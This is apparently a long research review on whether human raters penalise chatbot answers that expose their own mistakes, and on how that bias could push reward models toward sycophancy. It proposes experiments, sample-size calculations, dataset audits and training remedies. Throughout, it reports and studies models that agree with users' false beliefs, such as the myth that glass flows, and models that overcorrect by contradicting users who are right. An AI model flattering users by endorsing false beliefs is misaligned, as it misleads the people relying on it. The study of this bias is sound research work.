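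Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach made a similar comparison in *Not Learning From Failure* (2019). Their 1,674 participants answered questions with two options, so learning that they were wrong also revealed the right answer. They learned less from their own failures than from their successes, but equally well from other people's failures and successes. The researchers concluded that failure threatens the ego and makes people stop paying attention. The study measured learning rather than preference, but it suggests that people can respond differently to their own mistakes than to other people's, even when the information is the same.

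Changing a single pronoun may not be enough to expose anyone. Gok and Fyfe (2022), in *Learning from Failure with Self vs Task Focused Feedback*, told some people "You answered this question incorrect!" and others "The answer was incorrect!", and found no significant difference in how much they learned. The plain answer should therefore leave out the mistake rather than attribute it to "some people".

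The two answers also need to be the same length. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 people who had contributed to the PRISM dataset to compare four models. Each extra 100 characters in a model's opening answer multiplied the odds that people chose it by about 1.57. If length itself was responsible, about 45 extra characters, or eight words, would raise an answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to 55%. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, says people may think a faster answer is more reliable. So the experiment should show both answers in full, at the same moment and in random order.

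Tone is harder to match, and it varied along with disagreement in the experiments by Naveed and Fain. Outside readers could check that the two answers seem equally polite, but a remark that sounds neutral to them may sound curt to the person being corrected. The researchers could add a gentler version of the answer that exposes the mistake, such as "It's an easy mistake to make, but glass doesn't flow as you thought." If the penalty disappeared with that wording, tone would be the better explanation.

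This design probably underestimates the penalty. Raters who read about Sam's mistake made the same one, so they may feel foolish too. All raters also learn the truth before reading the answers, so the answer that exposes the mistake only reminds them of it, whereas an ordinary chatbot user learns of the mistake from the answer itself.

A separate group could therefore judge the original answers A and B before learning the truth, saying which is more accurate and which they prefer. Some may call B more accurate but still prefer A. If this happens more often when the mistake is their own than when it is Sam's, that would suggest an exposure penalty in more realistic conditions. But this version would miss raters who defend themselves by deciding that B is wrong, and only the version that reveals the truth can account for them.

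### What else to vary

Varying the label on the answers tests whether the discomfort is specific to machines. Some raters see both answers under a chatbot's name, and others see both under a person's. If raters penalized answers that exposed their mistakes only under the chatbot's name, that would point to discomfort with machines in particular. An equal penalty under both labels would mean that people dislike anyone exposing their mistakes. The bias would still affect preference data, because chatbots write the answers there, but superior machine competence would not be the cause.

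The researchers can also have some raters choose in private and tell others that an interviewer will go through their choices with them afterwards, much as in Almog's study of AI recommendations. The effect of being observed is hard to predict, because a rater might avoid the exposing answer to save face or choose it to look gracious. The private condition matters more, since most raters work without an audience.

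Some raters would first complete a self-affirmation task, usually writing about a value important to them, while others would write about something neutral. Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, proposed self-affirmation as a way to reduce biased evaluation. If raters avoid the exposing answer to protect their self-image, the task should make them less likely to avoid it. The task has to come before step 2, when raters learn that they were wrong. In four experiments in *When self-affirmations reduce defensiveness* (2010), affirmation after a threat helped only if people had not yet reached a defensive conclusion.

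None of these changes separates the exposure penalty from a dislike of contradiction, because people may mind contradiction more when they are the ones contradicted. To separate the two, the experiment needs questions of taste, which nobody can get factually wrong. For example, a rater who finds black-and-white films dull would choose between an answer that says "You find these films dull, but they aren't" and one that doesn't mention the rater's opinion. A penalty as large as the one for factual questions would suggest a dislike of contradiction.

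The table shows how each explanation predicts that a change to the experiment would affect the share of raters who avoid the exposing answer.

| Change to the experiment | Dislike of machines | Sincere disbelief | Dislike of contradiction | Exposure penalty | Tone or length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mistake is the rater's own, not a stranger's | Same | Same | Higher | Higher | Same |
| The rater chooses before learning the truth | Same | Higher | Higher | Unclear | Same |
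| The question is about taste, not fact | Same | Same | Same | Lower | Same |
| Both answers have a machine label, not a human one | Same | Same | Same | Higher, if machines are the problem | Same |
| Someone will review the choice | Same | Same | Unclear | Unclear | Same |
| The rater completes a self-affirmation task | Same | Same | Perhaps lower | Lower | Same |

Only the exposure penalty predicts both a higher share for the rater's own mistake and a lower share for questions of taste. The predictions for tone assume that the wording is equally polite to the rater and to Sam.

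### A result that would refute the exposure penalty

The hypothesis would fail if raters chose the answer that exposed a mistake just as often when the mistake was their own as when it was a stranger's. This result would have to hold for machine answers, in private, on subjects the raters cared about, and with enough data to rule out all but a trivial difference.

The questionnaire in step 4 helps interpret such a result. If people felt no more threatened by the exposing answer, the experiment might have failed to make them uncomfortable. If they did feel more threatened but chose it just as often, discomfort doesn't affect choices.

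Measuring the threat with a single question is risky. Gok and Fyfe asked 324 people how far a round of questions had "undermined your self-esteem" on a five-point scale. People told they had failed averaged about 3.3 and those told they had succeeded averaged about 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance, although the earlier study had found a clear difference. Harari and Amir used five statements about self-threat, and people's answers to them agreed closely (a reliability of 0.92 out of 1), so their scale is better. Participants should answer these questions after making their choice, because being asked whether they feel incompetent may itself make them defensive.

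Explanations in the answers could also hide a bias against answers that expose a rater's mistake. *Learning from failure* (2024) reports six experiments with 1,306 people, which mostly confirmed that people learn less from failure than from success. But in a task based on a rule, this disadvantage disappeared when people received brief instructions about the rule after their feedback. Similarly, raters might not mark down an answer that exposes their mistake about glassmaking if it explains the subject well, but might still mark down a bare "You were wrong" heavily. The experiment should therefore include short answers as well as full ones.

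If self-affirmation made no difference, the hypothesis could still be true, because the self-affirmation task is unreliable. *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* (2015) combined 34 tests of whether it makes people more accepting of health warnings and found a small average effect of 0.17 standard deviations. Lyons, Farhart and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*, pooled political experiments by several independent teams and found practically no effect, even among the people who, in theory, should have benefited most.

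### Knowing more without correcting anyone

Another part of the experiment tests whether people rate an answer lower for showing knowledge they lack. This time the question, "Why are old window panes uneven?", has no false premise. Each rater compares a basic answer with an expert one that also explains the glass transition. Both answers are correct and equally long, and neither mentions the rater.

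An experiment could ask raters to choose between an expert answer and a more modest one. Raters may prefer the modest answer because it is easier to read, so all of them would see the same two answers. Beforehand, half would write their own explanation of the topic and half would read a stranger's. The writers would then have work of their own to compare with the expert answer. If superior knowledge makes people uncomfortable, the writers should choose the expert answer less often than the readers.

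This experiment would fill a gap left by Reich and Teeny's cartoon experiment, in which people who saw a funnier caption had not yet tried to write one. The two groups might also differ because writing makes people think harder about the question, which could help them follow the expert answer or notice its faults. A short comprehension test would show whether the writers understood the expert answer better.

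### How many choices the experiment needs

Suppose that raters choose the plain answer 50% of the time when the mistake is a stranger's and 55% when it is their own. In a purely random sample, the number of choices needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With shares of 0.50 and 0.55, n is about 1,560.

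Most experiments would ask each rater for several choices, which are not independent because, for example, someone who likes direct answers will tend to choose them every time. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of choices per rater and ρ is the correlation between choices by the same rater. With 20 choices each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. Each group then needs about 4,500 choices, and the two groups together need about 450 raters. The experiment can expose a rater's mistake only on questions the rater gets wrong, so if people get 60% of the questions wrong, each must answer about 33 to supply 20 usable choices.

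A difference of 5 points is worth this effort. It corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2. Under ideal training, a model that starts evenly split would then give the favoured answer 73% of the time at β = 5 and 98% at β = 20.

Showing each rater both kinds of mistake would require fewer choices. A rater's liking for directness affects both kinds of choice and cancels out in the comparison, so about 1,400 choices of each kind could be enough. But raters who see both may guess what the experiment is about, and some people probably mind exposure more than others, which would increase the number of choices needed.

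Other goals need more data:

- To rule out a penalty larger than 2 points, each group needs about 14,000 choices. With 4,500, a result of exactly zero would still be compatible with a penalty of up to 3.5 points.
- To test whether a 5-point penalty under the machine label vanishes under the human label, the experiment needs about four times as many choices in total as the basic comparison, because it has to estimate a difference between two differences.
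- To test whether self-affirmation halves a 5-point penalty, it needs about 16 times as many, or some 145,000 choices. Given how weak the task usually is, this part may not be worth running unless the basic penalty turns out to be large.

Raters are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who judged the same two answers in two sessions preferred the same one in 68% of 75 comparisons. If everyone has a settled preference and records it correctly with the same probability each time, that probability is 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A 5-point shift in settled preferences would then appear as only 3 points in the data, and detecting it would take about 12,600 choices per group. Raters could be even less consistent on closely matched answers. When people had called one answer only slightly better, they chose it again 58.6% of the time.

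### Training two reward models on the same answers

The rating experiment can show that people mark down exposing answers, but not that a reward model learns to do the same on questions it has never seen. To test that, researchers could collect two sets of labels for the same prompts and answers, one from the people who wrote the prompts and one from independent raters. They could then train a reward model on each set, using the same starting model and settings.

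They compare the two models' tilt on new prompts. Shapira and colleagues defined tilt as the mean reward gap between answers that accept a user's false belief and answers that correct it. If labels from prompt writers produce a larger gap, author-coupled labelling makes the reward model favour agreement more. The researchers should also measure the reward gap between accurate plain answers and accurate exposing answers, because that is closer to the penalty itself.

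Reward models trained on the same labels can differ by chance, so researchers comparing prompt writers' labels with independent raters' labels should train several models on each set. Careless labels also shrink every score difference. If independent raters paid less attention than prompt writers, their models would appear less biased even if the raters were just as biased. Researchers can check for this with pairs in which one answer is plainly better, since carelessness would shrink that score difference too.

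If the model trained on prompt writers' labels showed a larger tilt, the cause could be either personal involvement or false belief, because prompt writers are more likely to believe the myth in their own question. Shapira and colleagues base their conjecture about who labels the answers on this tendency. A third set of labels, from independent raters who hold the same false belief, would help separate the two causes. Any difference between these believers and the other independent raters would come from belief, and any remaining difference between the believers and the prompt writers would come from personal involvement.

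Prompt writers differ from outsiders in knowing what they meant, as well as in pride. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), outsiders labelled the emotions in other people's posts, and their agreement with the people who wrote the posts ranged from 0 to 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The purpose of a factual question should be easier to read than an emotion, but an outsider may not know that the user wanted a one-sentence answer. Comparing the two groups on prompts without mistakes would show how much they differ for reasons like this.

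Kirk and colleagues have in effect run half of this test. They trained small Llama models on PRISM, in which people rated answers to their own prompts. A language model scored these models' conversations 0.5 points higher for sycophancy, on a ten-point scale, than conversations from models without this training. People also gave higher ratings to more sycophantic answers when comparing answers of similar length. But Kirk and colleagues didn't train any models on independent ratings of the same answers, so the result doesn't show whether it mattered that people rated answers to their own prompts.

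The other half could reuse existing data. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes PRISM and Community Alignment as datasets in which people labelled answers to their own prompts, although Community Alignment also includes some ready-made opening prompts. Researchers would only need to buy independent labels for the same answers. However, many PRISM conversations were steered towards values and controversy, so the dataset may contain few factual mistakes to correct.

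### Searching existing datasets

Audits of published preference data are cheaper than new experiments and cover choices that people made without knowing about the hypothesis. Researchers could collect every comparison in which one answer points out a user's mistake and count how often raters rejected that answer.

*Dataset Featurization* (2025) came close to detecting the bias with such a search but stopped short. It used an automated method to describe the answers in HH-RLHF with 50 features, then estimated how much each feature helped or hurt an answer. The feature "implies a misunderstanding" hurt, with a coefficient of −0.215. Only "includes educational content", which helped (+0.283), had a coefficient of larger magnitude.

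The negative coefficient looks like an exposure penalty, but the feature doesn't specify who misunderstood. Raters may have rejected answers that told users they were mistaken, or answers in which the chatbot had misread the question. Answers that taught something tended to win, so the positive coefficient is mild evidence against a dislike of superior knowledge, though those answers may have won for other reasons.

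*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes a more direct approach. A language model proposes principles that might explain raters' choices and records which answer each principle favours. The researchers then test how well the principles predict other choices in the same dataset. They did this with PRISM, Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval, an instruction-following dataset. An auditor could add the principle "prefer the answer that does not mention the user's mistake" and see whether predictions improve. Even if they did, the raters might have followed a different rule that usually favours the same answers.

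Most of the missing information is about the raters. *PEARL* (2026) lists no persistent user identities for Chatbot Arena or HH-RLHF, so an auditor can't follow one person's reactions across comparisons. PRISM identifies its 1,500 raters by number and includes a survey of them, but the survey covers what they want from an AI, not what they believe about topics such as window glass. Without a record of what raters believed before they read the answers, an auditor can't distinguish someone who felt shown up from someone who thought the correction was false.

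Repeated comparisons are rare too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM for people who had rated identical exchanges more than once. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The greeting gave the rater no reason to feel outdone, so an auditor who finds a few low scores for corrections needs to know how much the same raters' scores vary anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used datasets lack the repeated items, reworded items or timing data needed to measure that variation.

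New preference datasets could fill the biggest gap in existing ones by asking raters for their own answer before showing them any responses. Asking might change how they rate the responses, though, because people who have committed to an answer may feel more foolish when it turns out to be wrong. Researchers could test for this by asking only a random half of the raters and comparing the two groups' ratings.

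### An audit plan for raters under strain

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* contains the most detailed published plan for auditing a bias caused by raters' feelings, in this case distress. In it, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under long psychological strain may come to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them unconditionally and delay practical advice. A model trained on their choices would answer distressed users in that style. The plan makes five predictions, but testing most of them requires information that outsiders don't have.

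| Prediction | What testing it requires |
|---|---|
| Raters prefer unconditional validation more as their exposure to distressing material grows | Companies' private records of individual raters |
| The style is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral ones | Public models are enough to look for the pattern |
| Models trained with different raters differ most on emotional prompts | Models known to have had different raters or working conditions |
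| Affected models validate distressed users much more than they redirect them towards help | The same |
| On prompts at the border between support and refusal, affected models support more and refuse less | The same |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot on Tülu 3 8B at three stages: after training on example answers, after preference training, and after further training with automatically checked rewards. Each version would answer each of 200 prompts five times. Half of the prompts concern trauma or loneliness, a quarter are neutral, and a quarter are borderline safety cases. Software would measure features such as how early the first validating sentence appears.

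The plan sets its standards of success in advance, which makes it harder to count any small difference as a success afterwards. Automatic classifications must agree with independent ones at a kappa above 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Continuous measures derived from these classifications need an intraclass correlation above 0.7, and repeat runs of the same prompts should correlate above 0.7. The difference between emotional and neutral prompts must then vary between the versions by more than 0.3 standard deviations and remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

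The paper reports no results from its pilot, and a successful pilot would not show that raters' distress had any effect. GPT-4o, rather than people, supplied the preference ratings for Tülu 3's newly generated comparisons. If the style grew stronger after preference training, GPT-4o's habits would be a more likely source than raters' distress. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recognise this and present the pilot as a test of their measures rather than of the cause.

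The plan doesn't test the exposure penalty either, because raters' distress and embarrassment have different causes. Researchers could adapt it by replacing the emotional prompts with questions that contain a mistake, then measuring how early and how plainly each version corrects the user. They would have the same difficulty tracing any change back to the raters.

In any audit of paid raters, people who work for the same vendor under the same conditions may lean the same way. By the paper's calculation, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. An audit that treated all 1,000 as independent would greatly overstate its precision. An experiment can avoid most of this problem by randomly assigning raters within each vendor to the experimental conditions.

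### Simulated raters

A language model imitating human raters could supply 145,000 choices in an afternoon. Some evidence supports this shortcut. When Kirk and colleagues asked GPT-4o to imitate each of their participants, its aggregate rankings of the four models correlated almost perfectly with the participants'. It also favoured long and sycophantic answers about as much as people did.

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) ran the same experiment on people and on GPT-4o and found widely different results. GPT-4o imitated individuals poorly. Given the same four conversations that a participant had held, it picked that person's favourite 40% of the time. When it held its own conversations, it did so 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own rankings and ratings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. GPT-4o was also much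 more influenced than people by where an answer appeared on the screen.

Individual accuracy would matter less if the simulation got the average penalty right, but to do that it has to reproduce the reaction of someone who believes the glass myth, discovers that it is false and feels foolish. In Huang's comparison with real users, a GPT-based simulator sometimes corrected the claim that its simulated user was supposed to believe.

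Researchers can add the missing psychology to the simulation, but the results may then only reflect their own theory. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) tested whether self-affirmation reduces attitude change in simulated people. Self-affirmation reduced it when the researchers had built a psychological theory into how the simulated people made decisions, but had almost no effect in a minimal version without one. Similarly, a simulated rater instructed to protect its self-esteem would probably show an exposure penalty, and one without that instruction might not, regardless of how real raters behave.

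Real raters would still have to make the choices in the rating experiment, so simulation is more useful for finding faults in the questions before they see them. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool that generates 50 imaginary participants with different backgrounds and lets researchers check from their reasoning whether they understood a question as intended. Researchers might learn that some readers take "Sam thought that glass flows" as a joke, or think that the plain answer dodges the question.

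## Ways to reduce the bias in the data or in training

Developers can try to reduce the suspected bias before anyone runs these experiments. They can change who rates the answers, how corrections in those answers are worded, which of the raters' choices they keep, and what they train the model to maximise. No published study appears to have tested any of these remedies on the exposure penalty, so the evidence comes from related problems.

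### Changing who rates and what they know

The simplest remedy is independent labelling, in which people other than the user rate the answers, so that raters don't judge corrections of their own mistakes. This should help least with popular myths, because many outsiders believe those too. Outsiders also know less about what the user wanted, so a developer could have users judge whether an answer was useful and outsiders judge whether it was true.

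Raters could also check the facts before they choose, which can improve the data even when it creates an exposure penalty in someone who had none. Suppose answer B leads by 1 point, but a rater who believes the window glass myth takes off 1.5 points because B seems false. B then trails by 0.5 points and wins 38 comparisons in 100. If the same rater first reads a reliable reference, they accept that B is right but feel foolish, and take off only 0.5 points for that. B then leads by 0.5 points and wins 62 in 100.

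The main drawback is that checking takes time, and many raters would skip it if they could, as many participants did in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. A developer could show raters a verified answer instead, but someone would have to verify it first.

A third option is to tell raters what the system can and can't do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether raters' beliefs about a system's abilities affect their choices. Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly and worse if it drives clumsily, so a rater's preference should depend on how well the car will drive after training.

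The researchers recruited 259 people to compare pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. One video in each pair showed faster driving with little room for error, and the other showed slower, safer driving. Before the comparisons, one group watched the car overtake safely, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. The researchers removed people who failed attention checks and evened out the groups, which left 138 participants. They analysed only the choices that these participants were extremely confident about.

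People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe overtaking (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one from the crash group would lean further towards caution about two times in three, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing, so the study shows that opposite impressions can lead raters to different preferences, but not that a briefing changes raters' choices compared with no briefing.

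Dandekar and colleagues also simulated raters with accurate and inaccurate beliefs about how often an agent would make random moves. Accurate beliefs produced the best-performing agent at three of the four levels of randomness. At the fourth, where a tenth of the moves were random, raters who assumed the agent was flawless produced a better-performing one. The researchers recommend telling raters about the model's known limitations and showing them how the current model behaves as training proceeds.

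People who rate a chatbot would need a different briefing, one that tells them how often it is right on the subject they are rating. A physicist might then take its corrections seriously, although a rater who trusts the chatbot more also has more reason to feel foolish when it corrects them. Exaggerating the chatbot's accuracy would do harm, because raters might then approve its mistakes.

### Correcting people politely

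If raters dislike the way an answer corrects them, gentler wording might reduce the penalty. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) compared three ways for a chatbot to tell people that they were about to do the wrong thing. The 158 participants imagined scenarios such as resolving to eat more healthily and then telling the chatbot they were planning a fast-food dinner.

The direct chatbot told them what they should not do and what they should do instead. The polite one asked whether they had considered an alternative. The third pretended to let its disapproval slip out before correcting itself. Participants rated the messages on seven-point scales.

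| Average rating | Direct | Polite | Slip of the tongue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Guilt and shame | 2.29 | 2.10 | 2.53 |
| Threat to one's freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

Politeness made people less angry and made the advice more persuasive, though some found it boring. It did not significantly reduce guilt and shame compared with the direct style. Shame is the feeling in the table closest to the discomfort behind the exposure penalty, so politeness may do more for people who resent being told what to do than for people who feel foolish. However, Cox and colleagues studied advice about habits such as diet and travel, and no participant was wrong about a fact.

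In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took replies telling Reddit users that they had behaved badly, and had a language model rewrite them to show more understanding of the user's point of view without changing the verdict. Two hundred onlookers rated both versions on a seven-point scale. The rewrites scored 1.50 points higher when a person had written the original, but only 0.13 points higher when a chatbot had. Chatbots were already much more tactful than Reddit commenters, so extra tact may now do little to raise their ratings.

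Asking a model for tact can also change its verdict. Isley and colleagues compared models' judgements of a dispute when it was told from the user's side and when it was told neutrally. A score of 0.5 means that hearing the user's side made no difference on balance, and a higher score means that the model went easier on the user. Instructing the models to be more receptive raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models instead reached a verdict first and then reworded it, they became much more tactful, but their scores were 0.48 and 0.50. This method requires a second round of writing for every answer.

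A polite correction can fail if the user doesn't notice it, as often happened with indirect pushback in *Pushback in a Haystack*. The researchers note that guidelines for teaching materials recommend clear phrases such as "This is incorrect". A correction can be both clear and kind, as in "No, glass doesn't flow at room temperature, although many people learn at school that it does." If raters' instructions require the answer to say plainly that the claim is false, raters shouldn't end up preferring a vague answer just because it is pleasant.

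### Removing inconsistent raters

After collecting people's choices, a developer can discard those that look unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100. They looked for people who gave very different ratings to similar requests. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

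Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The inconsistent half of the raters had given ratings about 13 points lower on average than the other half, so their errors did not cancel out. But this doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. Someone who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent, so a consistency filter may favour severe raters whether or not they are right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

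A more basic problem with using consistency filters against the exposure penalty is that a rater can be biased in the same way every time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That rater passes every consistency check, and so would one who always takes it to mean "kind to the user" and therefore rejects corrections.

Filtering out inconsistent raters could even make the bias worse. In one earlier example, B's quality gives it a lead of only 0.3 points, and a quarter of raters take 2 points off B for correcting them. These sensitive raters choose A about 85% of the time and would repeat their choice about 74% of the time. The other raters find the two answers nearly equal and would repeat their choice only 51% of the time. If the developer dropped the less consistent half of the raters and kept all the sensitive ones, A's share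 would rise from 53% to 64%.

The checks also cost money, because raters have to judge some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues think even a small set of repeated items would be informative. Developers can't easily avoid the expense by screening applicants for demographic and psychological traits, since these explained almost none of the inconsistency.

### Giving suspect choices less weight

A developer can also keep every choice but learn less from the ones that look biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have an AI judge estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced a choice. They turn this into a weight between 0 and 1:

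w = σ(k × (θ − D))

Here θ is the value of D at which the weight is one half, and k controls how sharply the weight falls around it. The weight then enters the Bradley–Terry model:

P(chosen answer preferred) = σ(w × (r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

The paper calls the weight β, but it is unrelated to optimisation pressure. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.2 has a weight of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 has a weight of 0.05. When two answers have equal scores, the choice with D = 0.8 moves their scores apart only a twentieth as much as the choice with D = 0.2.

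The researchers tested the method on questions that tempt people into known errors. In a famous example, most people think that a former student activist called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. The researchers simulated biased labels, without human raters, by marking the tempting answer as preferred a fixed share of the time, then trained a small Mistral model on these labels. Before this training, the model answered 42.4% of the questions correctly.

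| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct answers after ordinary training | Correct answers with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Giving every choice the same low weight did not help, presumably because the reward model can compensate by widening the gaps between scores. The method works only if the AI judge can distinguish biased choices from sound ones. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it identified less than 55% of the time.

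An exposure penalty would probably be one of the difficult ones. If the rater chose the myth, a knowledgeable judge can tell that the choice was wrong, but not whether the rater felt foolish or sincerely believed the myth. If both answers were accurate and the rater chose the one that didn't mention their mistake, the choice looks reasonable. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to calibrate the judge on the larger dataset, but no labelled examples of an exposure penalty exist.

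A judge that flagged every vote against a correction would distort the data in the other direction. Suppose that B deserves a lead of 1 point and the penalty has cut its share to 62% of choices. If the judge sets D at 0.8 for every choice of A and at 0.2 for every choice of B, the reward model learns a lead of about 4.3 points and favours corrections far more strongly than their quality justifies.

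Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a model decide what people really prefer risks paternalism. Their defence is that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. Correcting for the exposure penalty cannot yet be defended this way.

### Penalising agreement during training

The next opportunity comes after the reward model has learned the bias. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief:

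corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ(x) × g(x, y)

λ(x) = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀))

As before, g is 1 for an answer that endorses the false belief and 0 otherwise, β is the optimisation pressure, and m₁ and m₀ are the average multipliers for answers that agree and answers that don't. If ordinary training would not increase agreement, λ is zero and training is unchanged. Otherwise, λ is just large enough to keep agreement at its starting level. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, the resulting model is the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced.

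In the example where A leads by 0.1 points, λ is 0.1. With this penalty, a model that accepts the myth half the time before training at β = 20 still accepts it half the time afterward, instead of 88% of the time. Training on ratings without the exposure penalty would have cut the rate to 0.2%, so the correction keeps biased ratings from making the model worse but doesn't recover the improvement that unbiased ratings would have brought.

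Calculating λ separately for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with a single λ for all prompts that contain a false belief. They did not test either version. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when the reward model picked the best of several answers.

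The correction depends on reliably detecting answers that accept the myth. If the detector missed half of them, perhaps because they imply the myth without stating it, training at β = 20 would raise acceptance to 81%, not much better than the 88% without any correction. Training also reinforces the answers the detector misses, because an answer scores highest when the reward model rates it highly and no penalty applies.

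Agreement is also hard to distinguish from politeness. Under the grading rules in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), "I understand why you might think that" isn't sycophantic if a correction follows, but an answer that opens with "You are right" and then explains why the user is wrong often is. Isley and colleagues found that four common measures of sycophancy don't clearly separate agreement from politeness. Their tactful rewrites of Reddit comments scored as more sycophantic than the originals, even though nearly 98% kept the same verdict. A developer who used such measures to detect sycophancy would train the model to be blunt, which could make its corrections more unpleasant to receive.

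### Replacing the raters with AI

Replacing human raters with an AI judge would remove the raters' pride as a direct source of bias, but the judge may have absorbed human attitudes from the human writing and ratings it learned from. Shapira and colleagues suggest that their results support using feedback from explicit rules or other models, which is also much cheaper than paying people.

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) looked for one such attitude, algorithm aversion. In mid-2024 they asked eight models to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as estimating air traffic and recommending music. Every model rated the experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. The gaps tended to be larger for tasks where people in an earlier survey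 had shown more aversion, which is consistent with the models having picked up the attitude from people.

The models' stated attitudes were a poor guide to how they bet. Bo and colleagues showed them ten predictions by an expert, ten by an algorithm and the true outcomes, then had them bet on one of the two. One was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. Most of the models favoured the algorithm, and some bet on it even when the expert had clearly done better.

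When the researchers repeated the work in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average gap in trust between the expert and the algorithm had almost disappeared. The newer models rated the algorithm higher than the expert more often than the reverse, and were much better at betting on whichever had the better record. An inherited attitude can evidently fade or reverse within two years, so a developer would have to test each new model it uses as a judge.

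When an AI judge compares two machine answers, any general attitude it has toward algorithms would apply to both and cancel out. An inherited preference for agreement would still affect its choice, and the chatbot judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose sycophantic answers more often than people did. A judge could also learn to avoid embarrassing users by imitating raters who did so, without feeling any embarrassment itself. Developers can counteract this with written rules that reward clear corrections, but they then rely on the judge to identify which claims are false.

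### Correcting people who are right

All of these remedies can go too far and produce a model that contradicts people needlessly. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates several behaviours that a crude measure of agreement would count as the same. Agreeing with a user who says that 18 − 12 is 5 is sycophancy, while agreeing with a user who says 6 is genuine agreement. A model that answers 5 to avoid agreeing with the second user has overcorrected.

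*Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites evidence that suppressing the internal activity associated with sycophancy also makes models agree less with users who are right. The paper extends this finding to self-correction, in which a model fixes its mistake after a user objects. The size of the effect depends on how much the model can write before it answers. Even an objection that adds no information, such as "Are you sure?", can help a model find its own error if the model has enough space to reason.

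Simple prompts have side effects too. *Pushback in a Haystack* made models begin their answers with "Wait a minute". The models then challenged false statements more often, and in English some did so as often as when a user directly asked whether the statement was true. But some of the increase came with objections to correct statements.

The agreement penalty of Shapira and colleagues avoids this problem in theory, because it applies only when the user's belief is false. In practice, it also needs a detector to identify false beliefs. Suppose 10 of every 100 user claims are false, and the detector flags 90% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. It would flag 9 false claims and 9 true ones, so half of the flagged claims would be true, and training would discourage the model from agreeing with those too.

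Developers can catch overcorrection by testing each remedy on matched questions, in which the user is wrong in one version and right in the other. For example, the model should correct a user who says that glass flows and agree with one who says that it doesn't.
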